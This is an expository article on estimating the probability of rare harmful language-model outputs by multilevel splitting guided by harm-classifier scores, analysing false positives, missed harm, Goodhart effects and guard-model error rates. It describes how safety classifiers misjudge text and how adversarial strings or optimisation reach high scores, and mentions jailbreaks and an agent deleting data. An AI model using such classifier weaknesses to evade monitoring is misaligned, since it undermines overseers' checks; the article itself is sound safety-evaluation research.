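# Harm classifiers as level functions: false positives and exploitation in rare-event estimation for language models

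## Estimating rare harmful text by resampling on a classifier's score

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics for outcomes too infrequent to count directly, such as the failure of a well-built bridge or the passage of a particle through a radiation shield. Researchers have recently begun to apply its methods to language models. A language model generates text by randomly sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Nearly all of a well-trained model's answers are harmless, and the task is to estimate how rare the harmful ones are.

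Multilevel splitting, one of the older methods in the field, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It draws a batch of samples, keeps those that score closest to the event, makes altered copies of them and repeats. When the event is harmful text, the obvious score is the output of a harm classifier, a model meant to give more harmful texts higher scores. But harm classifiers make mistakes, and repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring texts may produce harmless ones that the classifier scores wrongly.

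### Why plain sampling fails

Any such probability is relative to a reference distribution of texts, such as the answers a model gives to one fixed prompt at its ordinary settings. Suppose harmful text has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under this distribution, or one text in a hundred million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message carried a risk of 10⁻⁸, ChatGPT would produce about 25 harmful answers a day.

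The simplest way to estimate the probability is to draw N texts, count the harmful ones and divide by N. For an event of small probability p, the relative variance of this estimate is about 1/(Np) (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021, *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*). A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred harmful texts, which at p = 10⁻⁸ means drawing about ten billion texts and judging whether each one is harmful.

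Smaller samples often give an estimate of zero. A million draws have a 99% chance of containing no harmful text, and a hundred million draws still have a 37% chance. If a million draws contain no harmful text, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about three in a million, which is 300 times the true value in the example.

### Multilevel splitting

Hodgson and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper on nuclear shielding by Kahn and Harris, who credited it to von Neumann. Others have rediscovered it many times since. Structural reliability engineers call it subset simulation, and *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Bréhier, 2015) lists nested sampling as another name for it.

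The method keeps or discards samples according to a score called the level function. A level is a threshold on that score. For text, with a batch of 20,000 samples and a survival fraction of one tenth, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 20,000 texts from the reference distribution and compute the score of each.
2. Set the first level at the score that the best tenth of the batch reach.
3. Discard the 18,000 texts below the level.
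4. Copy the 2,000 survivors, choosing among them at random with replacement, until the batch again holds 20,000.
5. Alter each copy in such a way that it never falls below the level.
6. Return to step 2 with the new batch, and stop once the level reaches a final value fixed in advance.

Each round asks only for an event that happens one time in ten, given what has already happened. Write S for the score of a random text and L₁, L₂, … for the levels. The probability of reaching the eighth level is then

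P(S ≥ L₈) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L₈ | S ≥ L₇).

This identity holds for any rising sequence of levels. The left-hand side is the exceedance probability, the probability under the reference distribution that a text scores at or above the highest level. Splitting estimates each factor on the right by the fraction of the batch that survives that round, then multiplies the fractions. If a fraction of 0.1 survives each of eight rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸.

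Real runs seldom come out so evenly, because the highest-scoring tenth of the last batch usually scores somewhat above the final level. The algorithm then sets the level to the final value and counts the texts that reach it. If 4,600 of the 20,000 texts do so in the eighth round, the last factor is 0.23 and the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.23 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), whose method *SCARCE* applies subset simulation to attacks on language models, estimate that the number of texts needed is roughly the batch size times the number of tenfold steps. That makes 160,000 texts here, compared with ten billion for plain sampling. Their count leaves out the generations needed to alter the copies. If each copy goes through ten attempted changes between rounds, the run needs about 1.4 million more generations, but this is still about seven thousand times fewer than plain sampling needs.

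If the texts in each batch were independent, each round would add a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × N), or 9/N, to the estimate. Eight rounds would add 72/N, which gives a relative standard error of 6% at N = 20,000. Copies of a common ancestor are not independent, so the true error is larger, but this calculation does not show by how much.

The survival fraction determines how far apart the levels are. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that levels too far apart make each round a rare-event problem of its own, while levels too close together require many rounds. Bréhier notes that for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. Setting each level at the same quantile of the current batch makes them approximately equal without prior knowledge of the scores. The survival fraction is usually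 set to one tenth.

Splitting also gives an unbiased estimate when the levels are fixed in advance, meaning that its average over many runs equals the exceedance probability. Bréhier reports the same for an adaptive version under two conditions. The score must vary continuously, so that ties do not occur, and it must be possible to draw fresh samples from the reference distribution restricted to scores above any given level. A classifier that returns exactly 1.0 for a third of the batch violates the first condition, since no threshold can then pick out the best tenth. Bréhier concedes that the second rarely holds in practice, so step 5 approximates it for text.

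### Altering a text without leaving the level

If the copies were not altered, the 20,000 texts of the second round would be about ten copies each of 2,000 texts, and no copy could score higher than its original. The changes must take the language model's probabilities into account, so that a batch that follows the reference distribution restricted to scores above the level still follows it afterwards. Otherwise the next surviving fraction estimates the wrong conditional probability.

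The standard tool is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random change and then accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects for any difference in how likely the change and its reverse are to be proposed. The choice of proposal matters a good deal for text. *QUEST* (2024), a sampling method for machine translation, compared three proposals on one example by generating 25,000 candidate translations. The two that modified single tokens almost always lowered the translation's score.

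The alternative is to cut the text at a random point, keep what comes before the cut and let the model write the rest afresh. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use this move to steer a model's answers towards higher reward, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use it to explore unusual completions. Its great convenience is that the model's probabilities drop out of the acceptance rule. Let x be the old text and x′ the new one, with lengths |x| and |x′| in tokens, and let both share the same head up to the cut. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio is

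[p(x′) / p(x)] × [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)],

where p is the model's probability of a text and q the probability of proposing one text from the other. The first bracket reduces to the probability of the new tail given the head, divided by that of the old tail. To propose x′ from x, the procedure must pick this cut among |x| possible ones and then write the new tail, so q(x′ | x) is 1/|x| times the probability of the new tail. The reverse move has probability 1/|x′| times that of the old tail. All the tail probabilities cancel, and |x| / |x′| remains.

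Both papers combine this ratio with an exponential term that favours texts more the better they score. Splitting needs a strict threshold instead, but the same derivation carries over (this step is inferred from their formulas). The sampler rejects the new text if it scores below the level. Otherwise it accepts the text with probability |x| / |x′|, or with certainty if the new text is no longer than the old one. For example, if a text of 100 tokens regrows to 125 and stays above the level, it is accepted with probability 0.8. Without this correction, the batch would favour long texts in proportion to their length, because each possible cut is less likely to be chosen in a long text, so long texts change back more slowly. When all texts have the same length, the ratio is 1 and the correction has no effect.

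The rule doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so it works with a model available only through a commercial interface. It can also estimate densities far into the tail. Dorman and colleagues studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as plain sampling, they estimated densities orders of magnitude below those that 4.2 million direct samples could measure. Their lowest estimates have no independent check, however, because plain sampling is the only reference and it produced no samples that far into the tail.

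However, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested the sampler of Dorman and colleagues on events of verified probability and got no hits for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the sampler's reliance on local changes, which rarely lead from one isolated cluster of texts to another. They were proposing a rival method, and the sampler they tested does not use levels, so the result does not settle how well splitting would work. But splitting with regenerated text also relies on local changes and has the same weakness. Regenerating from a late cut changes little, while regenerating from an early cut discards most of what made the text score highly, so the new version often falls below the level.

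### What a harm classifier contributes

A level function has to rank texts long before a harmful one has turned up. A judge, meaning a model or procedure that decides whether or not a text is harmful, cannot do this alone. Given 20,000 ordinary texts, it will almost certainly label them all harmless, so there is no best tenth to keep and the first round cannot begin. Yang and colleagues make this point about an agent that might delete important data. Whether the agent deleted the data is well defined, but it does not measure how close a harmless run came to doing so.

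They also consider the ideal score for an unfinished text, which is the probability that the event will occur if the model continues writing. Before the first token, this equals the probability one wants to estimate, so computing it is no easier than the original problem. Training a scorer on the model's own output has the same problem, since at a probability of 10⁻⁸ only one text in a hundred million is harmful on average.

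A harm classifier avoids the shortage because its developers train it on examples from elsewhere, typically texts that people have labelled for content moderation. It usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the text is harmful. A moderation system only compares this number with a cutoff, but splitting can use the whole scale. Suppose a cake recipe scores 0.0002, a crime story 0.01 and a story whose villain prepares an unnamed poison 0.2. None of the three is harmful, but their scores put them in order, so the first rounds of splitting can move towards higher-scoring texts.

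The classifier is attractive because it provides that graded signal. Structural engineers can measure how far a beam is from its breaking load, but Wang and colleagues observe that no comparable natural quantity exists for jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to break its own rules. They therefore build a score from the internal states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. Liu and colleagues, who resample unfinished texts, likewise assume that the score defining their rare event will usually come from a learned evaluator.

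### A score that defines the event and a score that stands in for it

Before splitting was applied to generated text, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* to estimate how often a small random disturbance of an image makes a neural network misclassify it. Such a network computes one number per class and chooses the class with the largest. Their level function is the largest number among the wrong classes minus the number for the right class. It is negative while the network answers correctly and crosses zero where the answer changes, so they set the last level at zero.

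The same quantity therefore guides the search and determines whether a failure has occurred. If it guides the search poorly, the estimate is noisy, but any image that crosses the last level is still a failure. If no disturbance causes a failure, the score never reaches zero however long the algorithm runs, so Webb and colleagues had to add a stopping rule. It ends the run and reports a probability of zero once the running estimate drops below a preset minimum.

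Some questions about language models have the same structure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a model's internal activations to estimate how often a particular token scores highest among all possible next tokens. The model's own scores completely define this event. Dorman and colleagues' readability study also fits, as long as "hard to read" means a high value on their chosen readability formula.

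In their formal set-up, Liu and colleagues define the rare event as a classifier score above some threshold, and their estimator is provably unbiased for that event. Using it to estimate how often the model writes harmful text requires a further assumption, that the texts above the threshold are the harmful ones. As Yang and colleagues point out, the threshold would have to separate harmful from harmless text correctly across the whole relevant space of texts. No developer has had the examples needed to check this for texts that the model produces once in a hundred million attempts.

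In the experiments of Webb and colleagues, the last level is defined by misclassification, so any image that crosses it is misclassified. With a harm classifier, crossing the last level only means that a text has a high score, and the splitting run does not determine whether the text is harmful.

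## What the estimate measures when the classifier makes mistakes

A splitting run estimates an exceedance probability, which can differ from the probability of harm for two reasons. Some harmless texts score above the final level, and their total probability is the false-positive mass. Some harmful texts score below it, and their total probability is the missed mass.

### From exceedance to harm

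Let H be the event that a text is harmful, S its score and L the final level. Every harmful text scores either at least L or less than L, so

P(H) = P(H and S ≥ L) + P(H and S < L).

The last term is the missed mass. The term before it equals P(S ≥ L) × P(H | S ≥ L). The factor P(H | S ≥ L) is the precision at the final level, meaning the share of the probability above the level that belongs to harmful texts. This gives

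probability of harm = exceedance probability × precision at the final level + missed mass.

The identity is exact for any classifier and any level, but splitting estimates only the exceedance probability. Anyone who reports this estimate as the probability of harm is assuming a precision of 1 and a missed mass of 0.

For some events both assumptions are true. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the estimation problem for a formal yes-or-no property of a model's output, which a program can check without error. They test their methods on the next-token event that Parulekar and Liu later adopted. Because the check takes so little compute, they could also measure the true probabilities by running small models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. People could not read that many texts to judge which are harmful.

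An example with invented numbers shows how much the two assumptions can matter. Harmful text again has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Suppose that the classifier puts 90% of it above the final level, and that harmless text above that level has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exceedance probability is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.009 × 10⁻⁶,

which is about 101 times the probability of harm. The precision is 0.009/1.009, or 0.9%, so about 9 in every 1,000 final-level samples are harmful. The missed mass is 10⁻⁹. Putting these into the identity gives 9 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁸, as it should.

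The sampler is working correctly here. With a batch of 20,000 and a survival fraction of one tenth, the run needs six rounds. In the sixth, about 2,018 texts reach the final level, and about 18 of them are harmful. A bigger batch would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong value, 1.009 × 10⁻⁶. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the estimate implies about 2,500 harmful answers a day, but the true figure is 25.

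### What a benchmark can rule out

The obvious reply is that good classifiers have low false-positive rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that score above a given level, and recall is the share of harmful ones that do. By Bayes' rule,

precision / (1 − precision) = [P(H) / (1 − P(H))] × [recall / false-positive rate].

In the example, the classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶, so a harmful text is 900,000 times as likely as a harmless one to reach the final level. Harmless texts still make up 99% of the final-level samples, because they outnumber harmful ones overall by a hundred million to one. For half of the final-level samples to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be 9 × 10⁻⁹, or about one error in 110 million harmless texts.

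Ordinary test sets are much too small to show this. If the false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in n harmless texts is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. Excluding a rate above 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence therefore requires about three million harmless texts with no errors, and excluding a rate above 9 × 10⁻⁹ requires about 330 million.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested classifiers on 125 harmless queries, 50 of them deliberately difficult. None with at least four billion parameters raised a false alarm, but the 95% confidence interval for each one's false-positive rate still extends to 2.9%. (The interval is two-sided, so the multiplier is 3.7 instead of 3.) *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard against unauthorised access to web applications, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests and an upper bound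 of 0.22%. Both results are compatible with a false-positive rate more than a thousand times the one in the example.

Larger tests have found errors. Some of the lowest rates published in 2025 and 2026 for guard models, meaning classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model, are still well above one in a million:

- Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that four versions of Anthropic's classifiers flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. The final version flagged 0.05% in a month-long trial.
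- The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, which is about 19 conversations.

The lowest of these rates, 0.036%, is 360 times the false-positive rate in the example. The rates include any harmful queries that the classifiers flagged correctly, so the actual false-positive rates may be somewhat lower.

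A false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless texts are in the test. *Exstill* (2026) gives false-positive rates between 6.8% and 29.2% for four public guard models, measured by the developer of a competing model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a guard blocked 76% to 81% of harmless requests selected to be hard. It also explains that another study got a rate of 0.0% to 0.4% because the researchers had used the guard under test to choose the harmless images, and so removed most of its errors in advance.

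*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Even at a fixed reference threshold, its main detectors blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 such requests. Sets of hard cases like this one overstate the false blocking rate in everyday traffic, and sets of easy questions understate it. The identity uses the rate under the reference distribution.

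One could measure the classifier's false-positive rate by drawing three million texts from the reference distribution and scoring them all. If harmful texts have a probability of 10⁻⁸, the sample has only a 3% chance of containing one, so practically every text above the level would be a false positive. But this is plain sampling of the exceedance probability, which splitting estimates with less computation. In the example, the splitting run in effect measures the false-positive rate to within 1%, but only somebody who already knew that harm was much rarer than the estimate could recognise this.

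### Raising the final level

Published rates apply at thresholds that suit moderation, where a classifier must catch a reasonable share of harmful text. A splitting run can set its final level much higher, which reduces the false-positive mass but increases the missed mass. Precision improves only if the probability mass of harmless text above the level shrinks faster than that of harmful text, meaning that the score has a heavier tail for harmful text.

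Suppose each increase in the level removes 90% of the harmless probability above it but only half of the harmful probability. These numbers are again invented, and they favour the classifier.

| Final level | Harmless probability above it | Harmful probability above it | Splitting estimate | Precision | Share of harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9% | 10% |
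| One step higher | 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3% | 55% |
| Two steps higher | 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 18% | 78% |
| Three steps higher | 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 53% | 89% |

Precision rises steadily, but the estimate goes from 101 times too high to nearly five times too low. Two steps up, it is only 23% off, because the false-positive mass and the missed mass happen to nearly cancel. An estimate close to the truth at one level is therefore no evidence that the classifier is right about individual texts. If each step removed 90% of both the harmful and the harmless texts still flagged, the estimate two steps up would be 1.009 × 10⁻⁸, within 1% of the truth, but precision would stay at 0.9% and the run would miss 99% of the harm.

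Stricter thresholds can make a detector catch far fewer toxic prompts, though the measurements here are at false-positive rates far above 10⁻⁶. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on two collections of user conversations, ToxicChat and a subset of LMSYS-Chat-1M. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the original Llama Guard caught 5.25% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and 7.29% of those in the LMSYS-Chat-1M subset. At 0.01%, it caught 1.38% and 0.28%, respectively.

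Dividing recall by the false-positive rate shows whether the stricter threshold improved precision. Precision improved on ToxicChat, where the ratio rose from 53 to 138, but worsened on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where it fell from 73 to 28. On LMSYS-Chat-1M the stricter threshold discarded a larger share of the flagged harmful prompts than of the flagged harmless ones, and a splitting run that raised its level this way would have collected a worse sample. A false-positive rate of 0.01% is one error in 10,000 harmless prompts, so these last figures depend on a few harmless prompts and may be partly chance.

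Other detectors did much better. Hu and colleagues' detector still caught 53.62% on LMSYS-Chat-1M at the stricter threshold, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 56.95%. The ratio for OpenAI's service is about 5,700, the highest in these two comparisons. At a harm probability of 10⁻⁸, a precision of one half requires a ratio of a hundred million. No test has reached the levels where the ratio might rise that far, so any claim that it would relies on an assumption about the tails of the score.

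### When severity and error add up

A simple model shows how much depends on those tails. Let a text's score be S = V + X, where V is its true severity and X is the classifier's error. Suppose that V is standard normal under the reference distribution and that X is independent of V. A perfect splitting run then collects texts with V + X ≥ t, where t is the final level. The calculation below gives the mean severity of those texts as t rises.

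A high score can come from high severity, large error or some of both, and most texts that score above t have close to the most probable combination. Severity has a standard normal density, proportional to e^(−v²/2), so each further unit of severity reduces the density by a larger factor than the last. If the error is also standard normal, the same is true of error, and the most probable way to reach t is for severity and error to contribute half each. The mean severity of texts above t then grows like t/2, and at t = 6 it is 3.15.

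Now let the error have an exponential tail of rate 1, so that P(X ≥ x) = e^(−x) for positive x. Each further unit of error divides the probability by e, no matter how large the error already is. For a text of severity v below t, the chance of reaching the level is e^(v−t). The density of severity among the selected texts is therefore proportional to

e^(−v²/2) × e^v,

which is a normal curve centred on 1. The mean severity tends to 1 and stays there however high the level goes. Beyond that point, additional error is always easier to find than additional severity.

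If the tail is heavier still, for example if P(X ≥ x) falls like 1/x³, each further unit of error reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the last. As the threshold rises, the mean severity of the selected texts tends to 0, the mean over all texts, so a very high score gives almost no information about severity.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the normal and heavy-tailed results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but two of its theorems condition on a score above a threshold, as splitting does. Both theorems assume that error and severity are independent.

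One theorem says that the mean severity above t returns to the overall mean as t grows. It requires three conditions:

- Severity has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which means that a large sum of two independent errors is almost always due to one of them alone. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
- The tail of severity is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must tend to 0 for some p greater than 1.

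Under the other theorem, the mean severity grows without limit if severity has a finite mean but no upper bound, and if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0. Normal errors meet this last condition. Neither theorem covers an exponential tail of rate 1, because the ratio is always 1/e and the tail is not subexponential. The limit of 1 in that case comes from the direct calculation above.

The favourable theorem is less reassuring for estimation than it sounds. The figures below are calculated from the model. A text counts as harmful if its severity exceeds 5.61, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the standard normal distribution. With normal error, the probability that a text reaches level 7.94 is also 10⁻⁸, so a run that stopped there would give the correct probability. But only 1.7% of its final-level samples would be harmful, and it would miss 98.3% of harmful texts. For half of the samples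 to be harmful, the level must rise to about 11.0. The probability of reaching that level is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the run misses all but about one in seven million harmful texts.

If the classifier's error is exponentially distributed, precision never rises much above two in a million. That is 200 times the frequency of harm in ordinary text (10⁻⁸), but still too low to be useful for finding harmful text. If the error has a heavier tail, precision falls back towards 10⁻⁸.

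So even when the classifier's errors are light-tailed and independent, we can find harmful texts but not estimate how common they are. A high level may be the right choice for a red team, whose task is to find examples of harmful output.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of severity, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They give an example in which the error is normal with variance 4 when severity lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every severity, and the classifier scores severe texts perfectly. But severe texts are so rare that, at high levels, mild texts with large errors far outnumber them. Kwa and colleagues state that the mean severity of texts reaching t tends to 0 as t rises. Direct calculation gives 1, because mild texts near the upper end of the range need the least error to reach t. With either limit, mean severity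 stays low however high the score. A harm classifier could easily behave like this if it recognised real instructions for violence but was erratic on fiction or news about violence.

There is little evidence about actual tails. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. They take this as a sign, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. A sample of that size provides little information about events rarer than about one in 16,000, and results for a reward model may not hold for harm classifiers.

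Splitting uses only the order of the scores, so replacing every score by its logarithm changes the shape of the score distribution's tail without changing which texts survive. The theorems apply to the error on the scale where it adds to severity, and that scale can't be identified from a histogram of classifier outputs.

False positives distort the estimate only if the model has a realistic chance of writing them, so searching for misjudged texts is different from estimating their probability. In the same experiments, Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to find token sequences with high rewards. The best had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². A classifier may score such a sequence completely wrongly, but the sequence adds nothing measurable to an exceedance probability of 10⁻⁶.

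### Is an overestimate safe?

One might accept all this and still defend the estimate as conservative. If the true probability of harm is lower than the reported one, the error at least leads to more caution. Parulekar and Liu provide a way to make this preference precise. They measure the quality of an estimate r of a true probability q by the loss

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q) t^(−α) dt, with the integral running from q to r.

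The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalises overestimates relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high receives the same penalty as one ten times too low. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more. At α = 2 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton use, q/r − ln(q/r) − 1. That loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu keep it finite by adding a small constant to t in the weight t^(−α).

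The table applies the formula, without the small constant, to errors of a factor of 101, as in the running example. It lists the uses for which Parulekar and Liu recommend values of α in that region.

| α | Use | Loss if 101 times too high | Loss if 101 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Neutral comparison of methods | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | Safety oversight of a product | 3.6 | 95 |
| 3 | Audit for catastrophic risk | 0.49 | 5,000 |

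With α = 2, overestimating by a factor of 101 is about as bad as underestimating by a factor of 6.5. With α = 3, the loss from an overestimate can never exceed 0.5, which is also the loss from an estimate half the true value. An auditor who adopted this loss would penalize the false positives in the example only slightly, but would also penalize only slightly a method that reported a probability of 1 for every event, which would not help in deciding which model to release.

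Parulekar and Liu's experiments show that the choice of α can change which method performs better. They compared their splitting method with one by Wu and Hilton that cuts a model's activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, producing many artificial samples. At α = 1.5, splitting did better on models with one and four layers and about equally well on a model with two. At α = 2, Wu and Hilton's method, which tends to overestimate, had the lower loss.

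Their version of splitting works on the vector of activations just before the model computes its scores for the next token. The level function is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the final level is zero. Each round keeps the top 40% of 2,000 vectors, copies them, and alters the copies in 900 small steps. The steps follow a distribution fitted to the activations of ordinary inputs.

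This set-up has no classifier error, but an extreme vector may not correspond to any text a user could enter. Parulekar and Liu also trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail of the distribution. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence and "not certified bounds" on harmful behaviour.

They could tell which method overestimated because the benchmark supplied the true probabilities. With a harm classifier the direction of the error is unknown. It follows from the identity that

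exceedance probability − probability of harm = false-positive mass − missed mass,

so the estimate is conservative only if the false-positive mass is larger than the missed mass. Suppose, in a variation of the example, that the model also produces a second kind of harmful text with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and that the classifier gives all of it low scores. The probability of harm is now 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. The splitting estimate is still 1.009 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low, and nothing in the run has changed. Someone who assumed that false positives had inflated the estimate might even adjust it downwards.

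The conservative reading does hold in a weaker form. Since precision cannot exceed 1, the identity implies that

probability of harm ≤ exceedance probability / recall at the final level.

If recall is known to be at least 90%, the bound in the original example is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, whatever the precision. At the recall of 1.38% that Hu and colleagues measured for Llama Guard at its strictest threshold, the bound would be 72 times the exceedance probability. However, the bound requires knowing the recall on harmful texts that the model itself would write. A benchmark measures recall on harmful texts that somebody has already found and labelled, and it may lack a kind of harm for the same reason that the classifier overlooks it.

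Even a valid upper bound doesn't help much in comparing models. Suppose model A is the one in the original example and model B writes harmful text ten times as often, with a probability of 10⁻⁷. Suppose also that B less often writes harmless text that the classifier mistakenly flags, so its false-positive mass is 2 × 10⁻⁷. If recall is 90% for both, the estimate is 1.009 × 10⁻⁶ for A and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for B, which makes B appear more than three times safer even though it is more dangerous.

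Comparing two versions of one model raises a similar problem. If further training removed all harmful text from model A and changed nothing else, its estimate would fall by less than 1%. If training made harmful text ten times as common, the estimate would rise by 8%. Both changes are too small to distinguish from noise. Even with independent samples, an estimate from six rounds with 20,000 texts has a relative standard error of about 5%, and the error for the difference between two such estimates is about 7%. In practice, training also changes the model's harmless writing, so teaching the model to write fewer crime stories could halve the estimate without preventing any harmful answers.

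## Which texts reach the highest scores

Crime stories are one example of harmless text that a classifier may score as harmful. For splitting, it helps to separate three kinds of such text:

- A fluent false positive is an ordinary, readable text that the classifier misreads, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.
- An adversarial string is a sequence of tokens that raises the score without meaning anything harmful.
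- Degenerate text is what a model writes when generation breaks down, such as gibberish or one sentence repeated thousands of times.

Each kind's contribution to the false-positive mass is the probability that the model writes such text, multiplied by the share of it that scores above the final level. Suppose one answer in 10,000 quotes hateful language to criticise it, and the classifier scores 1% of these answers above the final level. These answers would contribute 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, which would account for the whole false-positive mass in the running example.

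### Fluent text that the classifier misreads

The most detailed evidence concerns hate speech. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short test sentences, grouped by the ability each one tests. They made the harmless sentences by changing hateful ones as little as possible, so that "I hate immigrants" became "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped the doubtful ones, leaving 3,728. They tested two classifiers based on BERT, an early language model from Google, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences that each system wrongly flagged as hateful.

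| Harmless sentences | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting hate to denounce it | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Negating a hateful statement | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Using a reclaimed slur | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Mentioning a group neutrally | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Praising a group | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Swearing at nobody in particular | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

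Perspective flagged 84% of sentences that quote hate to denounce it, but only 66% of those that use a slur as an insult. Swearing caused almost no errors, so the errors came from slurs, group names and hateful phrases, regardless of how they were used. SiftNinja made fewer mistakes on most harmless sentences because it flagged few sentences of any kind, catching at most 10% in each of the three most explicit groups of hateful statements.

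These systems are old, but later audits have found the same pattern. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged counter-speech (replies that oppose hate) and reclaimed slurs, and they missed hate speech in coded language. Relying on vocabulary in this way increases both the false-positive mass and the missed mass. Splitting on such a classifier's score would move the batch towards counter-speech and away from coded hate.

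Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) notes that a 2018 error analysis listed mentions of toxic phrases as a class of false positives. Newer models still misjudge context. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 slur-containing posts that members of the communities concerned had labelled. No system reliably agreed with the labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

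Guard models make similar mistakes outside hate speech. XSTest, a standard test, consists of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags 4.8% of them, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a newer guard. Good guards therefore classify most of these prompts correctly, but 4.8% is still a very high false positive rate for estimating an event of probability 10⁻⁸.

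Other tests give much higher rates, and different classifiers fail in different tests. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 2 flagged 90% of a set of safe texts about law and Llama Guard 4 flagged 63%, while two versions of Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. But *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models on other material, lists both the ShieldGemma series and Llama Guard 2 among the models that flag far too much safe text. Splitting runs guided by different models would probably collect different harmless texts.

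Hard harmless texts also affect some guards more than others. One guard in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked harmful requests at a rate 87 percentage points higher than ordinary harmless requests, but only 22 points higher than harmless requests chosen to be hard. For another guard, the gap shrank only from 80 points to 71. Splitting is designed to find hard cases, so the gap for ordinary requests overstates how well a guard separates harmful from harmless texts near the final level.

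People wrote most of these test sentences, whereas a splitting run collects text written by a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers some evidence on model-written text. It reports human grades for answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, collected by attacking four language models. The grades ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the number of answers fell as the grade rose, so explicit refusals were the largest group. Because these answers came from attacks, the proportions may not hold for ordinary prompts.

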